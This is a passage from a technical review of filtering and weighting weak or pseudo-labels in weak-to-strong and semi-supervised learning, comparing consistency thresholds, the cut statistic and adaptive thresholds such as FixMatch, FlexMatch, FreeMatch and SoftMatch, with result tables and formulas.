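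These gains are better evidence that consistency is a useful signal than Guo and Yang's gains on GSM8K, because they are much larger and the models can do the task. But they don't isolate the effect of dropping inconsistent answers. The most common of ten answers tends to be more accurate than a single answer, so part of the gain may come from better labels on the remaining questions. Shi and colleagues also tried several thresholds and describe their best figures as peaks, which suggests that they used gold labels to help choose the threshold.

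They then tried to make use of the questions the threshold had dropped. The newly trained student answered each of these questions ten times, and they added its consistent answers to the training set for a fresh copy of the strong model. This added between 0.6 and 1.8 points in the four settings, a small gain compared with the first stage.

Agreement between supervisors did not reliably improve on random selection in tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who averaged accuracy over five multiple-choice benchmarks and again compared equal numbers of labels. Keeping the questions on which two supervisors agreed helped some of the eight students by up to 2.0 points but hurt the three largest Qwen students by 0.9 to 1.3. Keeping the labels with the highest answer probability changed scores by between −0.3 and +0.4 points, while selection by a hidden-state classifier improved all eight students by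 1.0 to 6.2 points. They note that their selection scores could also serve as loss weights, but they test only filtering.

Agreement among different labelers avoids one weakness of asking a single supervisor again, since different labelers are less likely to share a mistake. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for judging individual steps of biological reasoning, has several weak supervisors label each step as good or bad and scores the step as

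1 − (variance of the labels)

For five yes-or-no labels, the agreement score is 1 when all agree, 0.84 for a four-to-one split and 0.76 for three to two. The score cannot fall below 0.75, so any threshold under that keeps everything. A second score measures whether the supervisors also judge similar steps consistently.

Guo and Yang suggest their approach would also work with human annotators, because it uses only answers. They acknowledge that human judgments vary for reasons their scores do not capture, such as bias and differences in expertise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* addresses this variation by estimating each annotator's reliability, inferring the likely true preference, and giving more weight in training to preferences on which annotators agree. It reports better results than standard training on human feedback. However, the method pools many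 people's judgments, so its success does not show that using one person's self-consistency would work as well.

Another option is to replace a weak label instead of dropping or discounting it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) use gold labels from other datasets to train a classifier that predicts whether the strong student can already answer a question correctly. If it probably can, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label blended with the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy was about 2.5 points higher than under naive training on each of three yes-or-no datasets. The paper compares the method with five alternative loss functions but not with consistency filtering, so it remains unknown whether replacing doubtful labels works better than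 removing them.

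## How recovered performance changes as the threshold rises

A higher threshold leaves fewer weak labels but a larger share of correct ones, so the student's accuracy should rise at first and then fall. Shi and colleagues tested this by training a separate student at each of seven or eight thresholds, on two datasets and with two pairs of models.

### Four sweeps on mathematics problems

The Llama 3 pair had 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the Deepseek pair had 7 and 67 billion. The confidence score was the share of the supervisor's ten solutions that gave the most common answer, so a threshold of 70% keeps a question if at least seven of the ten agree. The pools held 7,000 GSM8K problems and 6,000 MATH problems, and the MATH test had 500 questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

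| | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | Deepseek, GSM8K | Deepseek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.80 | 23.8 | 48.36 | 11.4 |
| Strong ceiling | 80.36 | 33.2 | 75.66 | 19.6 |
| Naive training | 75.20 | 27.2 | 62.39 | 16.8 |
| Threshold 30% | 79.37 | 27.2 | 68.68 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.51 | 29.8 | 70.96 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 78.99 | 30.0 | 69.74 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 80.07 | 31.4 | 70.35 | 15.8 |
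| 70% | 80.28 | 34.4 | 71.11 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.06 | 33.2 | 69.14 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.13 | 32.6 | 68.38 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.16 | 22.6 | 67.55 | not reported |
| PGR, naive → best | 7.19% → 98.56% | 36.17% → 112.77% | 51.39% → 83.33% | 65.85% → 119.51% |

With Llama 3 on GSM8K, PGR rose from 7.19% under naive training to 75.36%, 94.78%, 98.56% and 94.60% at thresholds of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. These changes look large because the supervisor and the ceiling are only 5.6 points of accuracy apart, so one point of accuracy corresponds to 18 points of PGR. Accuracy is nearly flat at thresholds from 30% to 90%, where all the scores lie within 1.3 points of one another and the sampling error of a single score is about 1.1 points. Only the score at 100% is noticeably lower. With Deepseek on GSM8K, the curve has a slight peak at 70%.

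Llama 3 on MATH comes closest to the expected shape. Accuracy rose 7.2 points between 30% and 70%, then fell 11.8 points by 100%, where the student did worse than its supervisor. Both changes are real, since the sampling error on 500 questions is about 2 points, but the difference between 70% and 80% is six questions and could easily be luck.

For Deepseek on MATH, the lowest threshold tested gave the best performance, and the best threshold may be lower still. At thresholds of 60% and above, the filtered students did worse than the naive one, so the 70% threshold that worked in the other three sweeps gave worse results here than not filtering.

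On MATH, the best threshold raised Llama 3's accuracy from 27.2% with naive training to 34.4%, a gain of 7.2 points, according to the paper's tables. The text of both the preprint and the published version instead gives 18.2% and 34.0%, a gain of 15.8 points. Only the tables fit the reported PGRs, since (27.2 − 23.8)/(33.2 − 23.8) is 36.17%, while a student at 18.2% would score below its supervisor and have a negative PGR.

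### Students above the ceiling

Both of the best MATH students beat the strong ceiling, so their PGRs exceeded 100%. One possible reason is that the filtered students trained on a chat model's step-by-step solutions, which may be easier to learn from than the gold solutions. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

Chance explains at least part of the excess. On the 500 test questions, the Deepseek student at 30% beat its ceiling by eight questions, and the best score in any sweep is the highest of several noisy ones. On a second test of 5,000 questions, the supervisor scored 9.34%, the ceiling 20.12% and the same student 19.96%, so the student's PGR fell from 119.51% to 98.52%. The PGR of the student at 40% fell from 100% to 76.44%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's weaker score on the larger test, but that change alone would have lowered the 30% student's PGR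 only to about 116%. Most of the drop came from the student's lower score and the higher ceiling.

The thresholds still ranked in the same order on the larger test, with 30% best, then 40%, then 50%. That test did not include the naive student, so it does not show how much filtering helped on those 5,000 questions.

### Separating the vote from the filter

On GSM8K, most of the improvement over naive training appeared at the lowest threshold. Llama 3 gained 4.2 points there, compared with 5.1 at its best threshold, and Deepseek gained 6.3, compared with 8.7. A 30% threshold drops a question only if no answer appears in at least 30% of the samples, which must be rare for a supervisor that is right 75% of the time. Filtering can therefore hardly have produced the 4.2-point gain in the Llama 3 sweep.

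A more likely cause is the vote, which labels each question with the most common of ten answers. Shi and colleagues write that conventional training uses the supervisor's generated answers directly and do not mention a vote, so the naive student probably had less accurate labels throughout. The filtered sets also exclude solutions that lack a valid answer or step-by-step reasoning, while the naive set may have kept them. There is no comparison with a student trained on the most common answer to every question, with no threshold.

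Comparisons within a sweep avoid the problem, because every filtered student learned from voted labels. Stricter filtering made a large difference in one of the four sweeps. Compared with the 30% row, the best threshold added 7.2 points for Llama 3 on MATH, 2.4 for Deepseek on GSM8K, 0.9 for Llama 3 on GSM8K and nothing for Deepseek on MATH.

Shi and colleagues also tested three classification tasks without voting, taking confidence from the supervisor's logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into answer probabilities. A finetuned Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised students with 7 and 14 billion. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and on the justice questions of ETHICS, they tried thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for each student. Only 7 of the 16 filtered students beat naive training, and the differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.0 points.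 On the science questions of SciQ they report only a 60% threshold, which added 0.4 points for the smaller student and 0.8 for the larger. Shi and colleagues suggest that logits are a poorer basis for a threshold than agreement among reasoned answers, but the absence of a vote may matter as much.

### Why the curve turns

At high thresholds, the labels kept getting more accurate while the student's accuracy fell, so the loss must come from what the filter removed. Shi and colleagues point to changes in the remaining questions. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5, and the average level of the kept problems fell from 3.48 without a filter to 2.66 at the strictest threshold. The mix of topics also narrowed, with counting and probability falling from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31% and several other small topics shrinking too. The test still had its full range of topics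 and difficulty, so the student was trained on easier and less varied problems than it was tested on.

They connect this to a theory in which a student can surpass its supervisor in two ways, by correcting wrong labels on the questions it trains on and by extending what it learns to the questions left out. The bound for correcting labels has a term proportional to 2α/(1 − 2α), where α is the share of wrong labels. This factor is 1 when 25% of the labels are wrong and 0.11 when 5% are, so filtering helps. The bound for extending to left-out questions requires them to resemble the training questions, and a strict threshold makes them less alike. The theory also assumes that more than half the labels are correct. On MATH, neither supervisor is close to that level before filtering, so the argument is only suggestive there.

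The sweeps do not isolate the effect of difficulty, because a stricter threshold also leaves less data. Shi and colleagues do not report how many questions each threshold kept. They trained for two passes over the data in batches of 128, or about 94 updates for all 6,000 MATH questions. If a threshold kept one question in ten, the student would get only about 10 updates. A large pretrained model might well need more than that to adapt to the task, so too little training could explain the collapse of Llama 3 on MATH at 100%. Relabeling the dropped questions in the second stage brought back harder problems, but it also enlarged the training set.

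Other experiments suggest that easy questions do less harm than this account implies. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions with correct labels usually recovered most of the gap on hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues selected weak labels with a hidden-state classifier that also favors easier examples, but they kept the size of the training set fixed. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on the selected labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on the same number of gold labels in five of eight pairings, and better in one. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 22.0% after training on the selected labels, and 22.9% after training on gold labels.

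A strict threshold seems to reduce performance much less when the pool is large enough to supply the same number of labels after filtering. If so, losing data matters at least as much as losing difficult questions. The cleanest test would train a student on gold labels for the questions kept at each threshold and compare it with one trained on a random set of the same size. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this for chess puzzles, but only at one threshold.

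### Selecting labels that agree with their neighbors

Lang and colleagues varied coverage directly instead of setting a cut-off on the score. They ranked their rule-based labels with the cut statistic, a measure of how often an example's label differs from those of similar examples. A pretrained language model turns each text into a vector, and each text is linked to its 20 nearest neighbors. A link gets the weight w = 1/(1 + distance), so closer neighbors count for more. If the two texts have different weak labels, the link counts as cut. The total weight of an example's cut links is

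J = Σ w, summed over neighbors with a different label

This total depends on how common each label is, so the next step compares it with what chance would produce. Let p be the share of all weak labels that match this example's label. If labels were scattered at random, J would have the mean μ and variance σ² below, and the score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

μ = (1 − p) Σ w

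σ² = p(1 − p) Σ w²

Z = (J − μ)/σ

The sums in μ and σ² run over all the neighbors. A low Z means the example agrees with its neighbors more than chance would explain. Suppose two of 20 equally close neighbors disagree. If half of all labels match the example's own, chance would give 10 disagreements and Z is −3.6. If 80% match, chance would give 4 and Z is −1.1. Agreement on a common label is weaker evidence because it happens more often by chance.

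Lang and colleagues trained a separate student on the 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of labels with the lowest Z, then chose the coverage that did best on a validation set with gold labels. The students were BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models often used for classification. They tested both students on seven text datasets with five ways of combining the rules' votes, which made 70 cases. Selection raised accuracy in 61 of them, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. When every case used the same coverage, 60% gave the highest median gain, 1.7 points.

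The gains varied widely. On SemEval, a task about relations between words, BERT's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 91.1% with one way of combining votes. On AGNews, a task of sorting news stories by topic, BERT's accuracy never changed by as much as one point.

The cut statistic selected better labels when it used better vectors. On IMDb film reviews with majority-vote labels, BERT scored 78.3% when trained on all the labels, 81.9% when the cut statistic selected labels using vectors from an ordinary BERT, and 87.2% when the vectors came from a BERT already finetuned on other sentiment data. The student was the same each time, so the extra 5.3 points came from the choice of labels. The finetuning used gold labels from a different dataset.

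Their theory gives an upper limit on the student's excess error that, for yes-or-no labels, shrinks as this quantity grows:

n × coverage × (1 − α − γ)² × (share of the rarer label)

α is the chance that a "yes" label is wrong, and γ is the chance that a "no" label is wrong. If both equal e, the first three factors become the number of kept labels times (1 − 2e)², which is the equivalent number of clean labels for the mean classifier. The last factor lowers the result when the filter keeps almost only one kind of answer.

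The proof assumes that the labels and the student's inputs are independent once the true answer is known. Lang and colleagues have in mind cases such as X-rays, where rules label each case from the radiologist's notes and the student gets only the image. If the assumption holds, a confusing note doesn't indicate a difficult image, so filtering the notes doesn't leave easier images. In the sweeps of Shi and colleagues, the supervisor and the student get the same question, so filtering by the supervisor's confidence also changes the mix of questions the student trains on.

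Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their text experiments have this problem and that selection may keep only easy examples. They add that the unfiltered labels already come from a skewed sample, since a rule based on the word "good" labels only texts that contain it. They recommend testing the finished model on a gold-labeled sample of the full range of inputs.

### Where the peak lies

Flat curves are common in these experiments. Performance on GSM8K with Llama 3 barely changes from 30% to 90%, and PAWS and ETHICS also show little response to the threshold. *CARPRT* (2026), which uses pseudo-labels (labels a model gives to unlabeled data) to reweight the text prompts of image classifiers, similarly reports that filtering the pseudo-labels brought small gains on some datasets and losses on others. Lowering the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 reduced accuracy on satellite images from 58.3% to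 54.9% and raised it on photographs of food from 85.2% to 86.3%. The average over six datasets changed by 0.2 points. Such small changes make the peak hard to locate even with gold labels.

The gain from filtering depends on how many labels are wrong and how well the score identifies them. A supervisor that is right 75% of the time on GSM8K gets only a quarter of its labels wrong, which limits how much filtering can help. The Llama 3 supervisor is wrong on about three quarters of the MATH questions, so filtering can improve the labels far more there, and the curve has a pronounced peak. But at such low accuracy, few questions reach high agreement, so a strict threshold leaves little training data. This is probably why the Deepseek supervisor, which is right on only 11% of the MATH test questions, did best with a low threshold.

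The best threshold also depends on the number of possible answers. Labels that are right half the time contain no information for yes-or-no questions but a lot for open-ended ones, where the wrong answers are spread over many possibilities. The shrinking factor for c possible answers, 1 − ec/(c − 1), approaches 1 − e when c is large, so n labels are worth about n(1 − e)² clean ones. In that case, adding a label helps if its chance of being correct is more than half the purity of the labels already kept. At a purity of 60%, a new label must have a better than 30% chance of being correct to help on open-ended questions, compared with 55% on yes-or-no questions.

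This calculation favors low thresholds in mathematics, and Deepseek's results on MATH support it. But the calculation does not explain why Llama 3 did so much better at 70% than at 30% on the same problems. Perhaps an answer shared by three of Llama's ten solutions has far less than a 30% chance of being correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

A fixed threshold can help or hurt depending on the amount of other training data. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), the medical vision-language model BiomedCLIP labeled tissue images for a smaller image classifier, which also had some gold labels. The filter kept images whose predicted probability of being positive was at least 0.70 or at most 0.03. It retained about 51% of the images and raised label accuracy from 72.8% to 83.6%. Filtering lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 when there were 20 or fewer gold labels,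 but raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were 50 or more.

The paper explains the reversal with two sources of error. When gold labels are scarce, the classifier mainly lacks data, and discarding half the weak labels leaves it with even less. With more gold labels, the supervisor's consistent mistakes matter more, and filtering reduces them. If the errors were all random, filtering would have made almost no difference, since by the (1 − 2e)² formula the full pool is worth about 0.21 clean labels per image and the filtered one about 0.23. Averaging over all the gold-label budgets would hide the reversal by mixing losses with gains.

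## Thresholds that change during training

In the experiments so far, the supervisor labeled the pool once, so its confidence scores never changed and the developer had no reason to move the threshold during training. In semi-supervised learning, by contrast, a model trains on a small gold-labeled set and a much larger unlabeled set that it labels itself. Its labels improve and its confidence rises as it learns, so a threshold that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Most of this work is on image classification, with as few as one gold label per class.

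### Pseudo-labels and confirmation bias

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used the simplest version. At every update, the network assigns each unlabeled image its most probable class, and training treats that pseudo-label as true. The loss is

L = (average loss on gold labels) + α(t) × (average loss on pseudo-labels)

The weight α(t) is 0 for the first 100 epochs and then rises steadily to 3 at epoch 600. If it is too high, the pseudo-labels disturb learning from the gold labels, and if it is too low, they contribute nothing. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adding unlabeled data reduced the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 gold labels and from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600. The method has no confidence threshold, although later papers credit Lee with one. At any epoch, all pseudo-labels count equally, and only α(t) protects the network from its early mistakes.

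A model that trains on its own labels can become more confident in a mistake without seeing any new evidence, a problem known as confirmation bias. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.60 to the wrong one of two classes. That class becomes the pseudo-label, and each cross-entropy update raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 minus its probability. With a step size of 1, the probability goes from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80 in three updates. Training on this example alone never corrects the mistake, because the label is always the class that the network already prefers. Only gold labels, or correct pseudo-labels on similar images, can correct it.

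Confirmation bias also makes the confidence score less reliable. Lee found that training on pseudo-labels cut the average entropy of the network's predictions on test images from 0.0317 to 0.0114. Some of that extra confidence was justified, since accuracy improved too. But training on pseudo-labels raises confidence in both wrong and right answers, so a high score late in training is weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears.

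### A fixed cut-off of 0.95

*FixMatch* adds a threshold and a harder task. The network labels a lightly altered copy of each image, which may be flipped or shifted slightly, and then trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. The loss is

L = (average loss on gold labels) + (λ/M) Σ 1[max(q) ≥ τ] × H(q̂, P)

The sum runs over the M unlabeled images in a batch. The network's probabilities are q for the lightly altered copy of each image and P for the distorted copy, and q̂ is the most probable class under q. H is the cross-entropy between that label and P, and the bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. In most of the experiments, λ is 1, τ is 0.95, and each batch has 64 gold-labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones.

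The sum is divided by all 448 unlabeled images, including those that fail the threshold. If only 45 pass, the pseudo-labels have about a tenth of their full influence. Few predictions reach the fixed threshold of 0.95 early in training, so the pseudo-labels start with little weight and gain more as the network becomes confident and more images pass. This has a similar effect to Lee's α(t) but needs no schedule.

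With 250 gold labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error. Raising the threshold to 0.97 or 0.99 increased the error only slightly, while a low threshold increased it by more than 1.5 percentage points. High thresholds do little harm here because the network sees each image thousands of times, so an image that fails the threshold now can pass later, when the network has a better label for it.

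The threshold alone gives little protection. When the network trained on lightly altered copies instead of distorted ones, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The full method reached about 95% with the same gold labels.

The result also depends heavily on which examples have gold labels. With one gold label per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 48.58% to 85.32% across random choices of the ten labeled images. The most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while with highly untypical ones the network reached only 10%.

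### Lower cut-offs for harder classes

Some classes are harder to learn than others, and a network may rarely be 95% sure of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for those classes. The natural guide would be the network's accuracy on each class, but measuring it takes gold labels that the method is supposed to save. They use a count instead. Let σ(c) be the number of unlabeled images that the network has labeled as class c with confidence above τ. The threshold for class c is

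β(c) = σ(c) / max(largest σ, number of images not yet counted)

T(c) = τ × β(c) / (2 − β(c))

Suppose there are 10,000 unlabeled images in three classes, with counts of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and 1,000 images not yet counted. Then β is 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the thresholds are 0.95, 0.57 and 0.32. The most probable of three classes always has a probability of at least 1/3, so the last threshold accepts every label in its class. At the start of training, when almost no images have been counted, every threshold is close to 0 and nearly all pseudo-labels are accepted. FixMatch accepts almost none at that stage.

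Training was much faster with these thresholds. After 200,000 updates on CIFAR-10, FlexMatch had 94.29% accuracy and FixMatch 56.35%. But on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, FlexMatch had an error rate of 8.19% with 40 gold labels, compared with 3.81% for FixMatch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because some digits are rarer in SVHN. FlexMatch lowers the threshold for a class with a low count, whether the class is poorly learned or just rare. The rarer digits' counts can never approach the highest count, so their thresholds stay low and admit wrong labels throughout training.

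### Thresholds that follow the network's confidence

FlexMatch still scales a preset threshold of 0.95. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to show why the same threshold has different effects at different times in training. In the model, each of two classes follows a bell curve along a line, and the classifier's boundary stays exactly halfway between them. As training proceeds, the classifier's confidence rises more steeply with distance from the boundary.

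If the two curves are two standard deviations apart and the steepness is 1, a threshold of 0.95 keeps 2.6% of the examples, and 99.8% of their labels are correct. With a steepness of 4, it keeps 65%, and 94% of their labels are correct. The classifier is right on 84% of all examples in both cases, so the change in coverage comes entirely from its confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the threshold should start low, to use more data, and rise as the network becomes more confident. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still gives this reason for the design.

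FreeMatch sets the threshold with running averages:

τ_t = λτ_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × (average top probability in the batch)

p_t(c) = λp_{t−1}(c) + (1 − λ) × (average probability of class c in the batch)

τ_t(c) = τ_t × p_t(c) / (largest p_t)

With C classes, τ and every p(c) start at 1/C. The constant λ here is between 0 and 1 and controls how slowly the averages change. It is unrelated to the λ in the FixMatch loss.

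*SoftMatch* removes the cut-off. It tracks the same running average of confidence, called μ, along with a running variance σ², and gives each pseudo-label a weight:

weight = 1 if the confidence is at least μ

weight = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / (2σ²)) otherwise

The table shows one invented step with four images. Before the step, the running average of confidence is 0.60, the class averages are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the variance is 0.04. The constant λ is 0.9 for all the averages. The calculations use the variance divided by 4, as in the SoftMatch experiments.

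| Image | Probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | FixMatch at 0.95 | FreeMatch threshold | FreeMatch | SoftMatch weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90**, 0.06, 0.04 | drop | 0.61 | keep | 1 |
| B | **0.58**, 0.30, 0.12 | drop | 0.61 | drop | 0.97 |
| C | 0.20, **0.70**, 0.10 | drop | 0.51 | keep | 1 |
| D | 0.30, 0.25, **0.45** | drop | 0.36 | keep | 0.29 |

The average top probability in the batch is 0.6575, so the overall threshold moves from 0.60 to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.6575 = 0.606. The running average falls to 0.243 for class 3 and rises to 0.410 for class 1, so the threshold for class 3 is 0.606 × 0.243/0.410 = 0.36. FreeMatch therefore keeps image D and drops B, although B has the higher top probability. SoftMatch uses all four images but gives D less than a third of the weight it gives the others.

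When weights replace a cut-off, coverage becomes the average weight, and purity becomes the share of the total weight that falls on correct labels. On a toy problem with four gold labels, FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were wrong. The *SoftMatch* paper claims that the method's average weight never drops below half the maximum. The claim holds if at least half of the predictions are above the running average confidence, which is likely late in training, when most predictions are confident and a few are less so.

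Both methods assume that the network is more often correct when it is more confident, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold relies on a heuristic of this kind. The heuristic failed on SVHN, where low thresholds early in training kept the network from grouping the images properly. They trained on gold labels alone for two epochs and then kept the thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, which makes FreeMatch similar to FixMatch on that dataset.

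### Results with few gold labels

Wang and colleagues and the *SoftMatch* paper ran these methods in shared code. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and STL-10 has 100,000 unlabeled images, some of which belong to none of its ten classes. The "cut-off only" column is pseudo-labeling with a threshold of 0.95 and no distorted copies.

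| Dataset (gold labels) | Cut-off only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch | All labels gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (40) | 74.61 | 7.47 | 4.97 | 4.90 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-10 (4,000) | 15.08 | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.10 | 4.04 | 4.62 |
| CIFAR-100 (400) | 87.45 | 46.42 | 39.94 | 37.98 | 37.10 | 19.30 |
| STL-10 (40) | 74.68 | 35.97 | 29.15 | 15.56 | 21.42 | not available |
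| SVHN (40) | 64.61 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 1.97 | 2.33 | 2.13 |
| SVHN (1,000) | 9.40 | 1.96 | 6.72 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 2.13 |

Using distorted copies affected error far more than the choice of threshold did. Adding FlexMatch's thresholds to the "cut-off only" method lowered its error on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels only from 74.61% to 73.74%. Adaptive thresholds helped most when gold labels were scarcest. With 4,000 gold labels on CIFAR-10, the four methods that used distorted copies were within 0.2 points of one another. The scores also somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best result from any point in training, and finding that point requires gold labels.

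Wang and colleagues also compared threshold rules on CIFAR-10 with 40 gold labels, leaving out a FreeMatch loss term that encourages balanced predictions. The fixed threshold gave an error of 7.47%. Adjusting only the overall threshold during training gave 6.06%, and scaling a fixed threshold of 0.95 separately for each class gave 5.13%. Combining the two gave 4.92%, about the same as FlexMatch's 4.97%. Most of the gain came from accepting more labels in the harder classes. A rule that kept a preset share of the labels did much worse, at 16.65%, probably because the right share grows as the network improves.

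### Starting from large pretrained models

The networks in the table learned from scratch, whereas a strong student is already pretrained. *SoftMatch* also tested a pretrained BERT, and adaptive thresholds still helped a little. On AG News topic classification with 40 gold labels, the error rate was 17.10% for FixMatch, 15.49% for FlexMatch and 12.68% for SoftMatch. On Yelp reviews with 1,000 gold labels, the three error rates were within 0.6 points of one another.

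*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test. It starts from CLIP and DINOv2, two image models pretrained on very large datasets, and uses six tasks that these models do poorly without finetuning, such as counting objects and grading eye disease. Each task had two amounts of gold data, which made 12 settings. LoRA and AdaptFormer are finetuning methods that change only a small part of the model. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over the 12 settings.

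| Model and finetuning | Gold labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | One model's labels, no threshold | Several models' labels, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

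FixMatch did worse than training on the few gold labels alone in all four rows, FlexMatch in three and SoftMatch in two. The three methods rank in the same order as before, so the more adaptive rules still helped, but often not enough to beat training without the unlabeled images. Results also varied widely between the tasks in each average. With CLIP and LoRA, FlexMatch raised accuracy on one counting task from 50.8% to 75.4% but lowered it on a depth-estimation task from 60.1% to 44.6%.

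Zhang, Mai and colleagues tried to give SoftMatch a better starting point on three datasets where it had done badly, by first finetuning DINOv2 on the gold labels. Continuing with SoftMatch then lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.5%, from 44.9% to 43.9% and from 54.0% to 50.1%. Adaptive weights therefore did not stop the pseudo-labels from undoing some of what the model had learned from the gold labels. All these methods may be weak partly because of their settings, which Zhang, Mai and colleagues chose without gold labels and which were on average 2.6 points short of the best available.

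The last two columns come from a simpler procedure. Models finetuned on the gold labels label every unlabeled image once, and a fresh copy of a pretrained model then trains on all of those labels. This is close to naive weak-to-strong training, except that the labelers are about as capable as the student. With one labeler, the procedure did between 3.1 points worse and 1.1 points better than using gold labels alone. With the labels of several models averaged together, it beat every threshold method in the table, so improving the labels helped more than selecting better among one model's labels.

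### What carries over to weak labels

When the labels come from a separate weak supervisor, these methods stop adapting during training because the supervisor's scores on the pool are fixed. FreeMatch's running average would settle at the supervisor's mean confidence, FlexMatch's counts would stay constant, and SoftMatch would use a fixed function to turn scores into weights. If the scores were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, FreeMatch's threshold would settle at 0.75 and keep half the labels. Halving every score would also halve this threshold, so it would keep the same labels, as a percentile rule would.

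The argument for a threshold that starts low and rises depends on the labeler improving during training, so it does not apply to weak labels that stay fixed. A developer could still show the student the most confident weak labels first, but this changes only their order. FixMatch's preference for very high thresholds does not carry over either, because FixMatch can use a dropped image later with a better label. A question that a weak-label filter drops stays out of training unless a better model relabels it.

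Separate thresholds for each class make sense for weak labels on yes-or-no questions, but open-ended answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, have no fixed classes to count. Text also has no exact equivalent of distorted copies, and the closest is Guo and Yang's use of reworded questions.

Confirmation bias takes a different form with weak labels because they do not depend on the student's current predictions. The student's own mistakes therefore cannot feed back into its training data. It can still learn the supervisor's mistakes, and unlike in semi-supervised learning, there may be no gold labels to correct them. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which a separate pretrained model supplies noisy pseudo-labels and the student also has a small gold set.

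A brief search found no study that changes a threshold on weak labels while the student trains. The nearest case is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which uses an adaptive threshold to convert the student's own predictions into yes-or-no answers and does not drop any weak labels. At each step, the threshold is set so that exactly half of the batch counts as "yes". If the student gives four questions probabilities of 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80, the first two become "no", although a cut-off of 0.5 would make all four "yes". This prevents the student from drifting toward one answer, but it assumes that the answers are balanced. The weight on these predictions rises from 0 over the first 20% of training, much like Lee's α(t). Burns and colleagues report that the balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets and a significant benefit in a few.

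*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) also adapts a weight instead of a threshold. Its loss mixes the weak labels with the student's own confident predictions, in proportions that depend on how reliable the labels seem. The student trains in three stages, on 500,000, 100,000 and 100,000 pairs of videos. Confirmation bias can return in both methods because the student's predictions become part of its target.

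The labels can also change between rounds of training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use each trained student to supervise the next, filter the labels it produces, and report that the gains compound over the rounds. The confidence scores shift as the supervisor improves, so a cut-off chosen for the first supervisor may keep too many or too few labels from the next. Adjusting the cut-off once per round would be the closest equivalent to FreeMatch, which adjusts its own at every step.

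## Soft labels, confidence losses and the weights they imply

A developer who drops or reweights labels sets their weights directly. Some loss functions also make certain labels count for less, without anyone assigning them a weight. The gradient of such a loss on a label shows how much that label counts, because it determines how far and in which direction the label moves the student at each update.

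### Soft labels and weighted hard labels

Take a yes-or-no question and let p be the student's probability of "yes". The network computes p from a single number z, its logit, as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising z raises p. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of s. If the student trains on s as a soft label, the loss and its gradient with respect to z are

loss = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

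gradient = −s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = p − s

Training moves z against the gradient, so p rises when it is below s, falls when it is above s, and stops at s. Now suppose the developer rounds the label to a hard "yes" and multiplies the loss by a weight w:

loss = −w ln p

gradient = −w(1 − p)

This gradient is negative for every p below 1, so the student keeps moving toward certainty, and a smaller weight only slows it down. The table shows the push on z, which is the gradient with its sign reversed.

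| Student's probability of "yes" | Soft label of 0.6 | Hard "yes" with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.08 |
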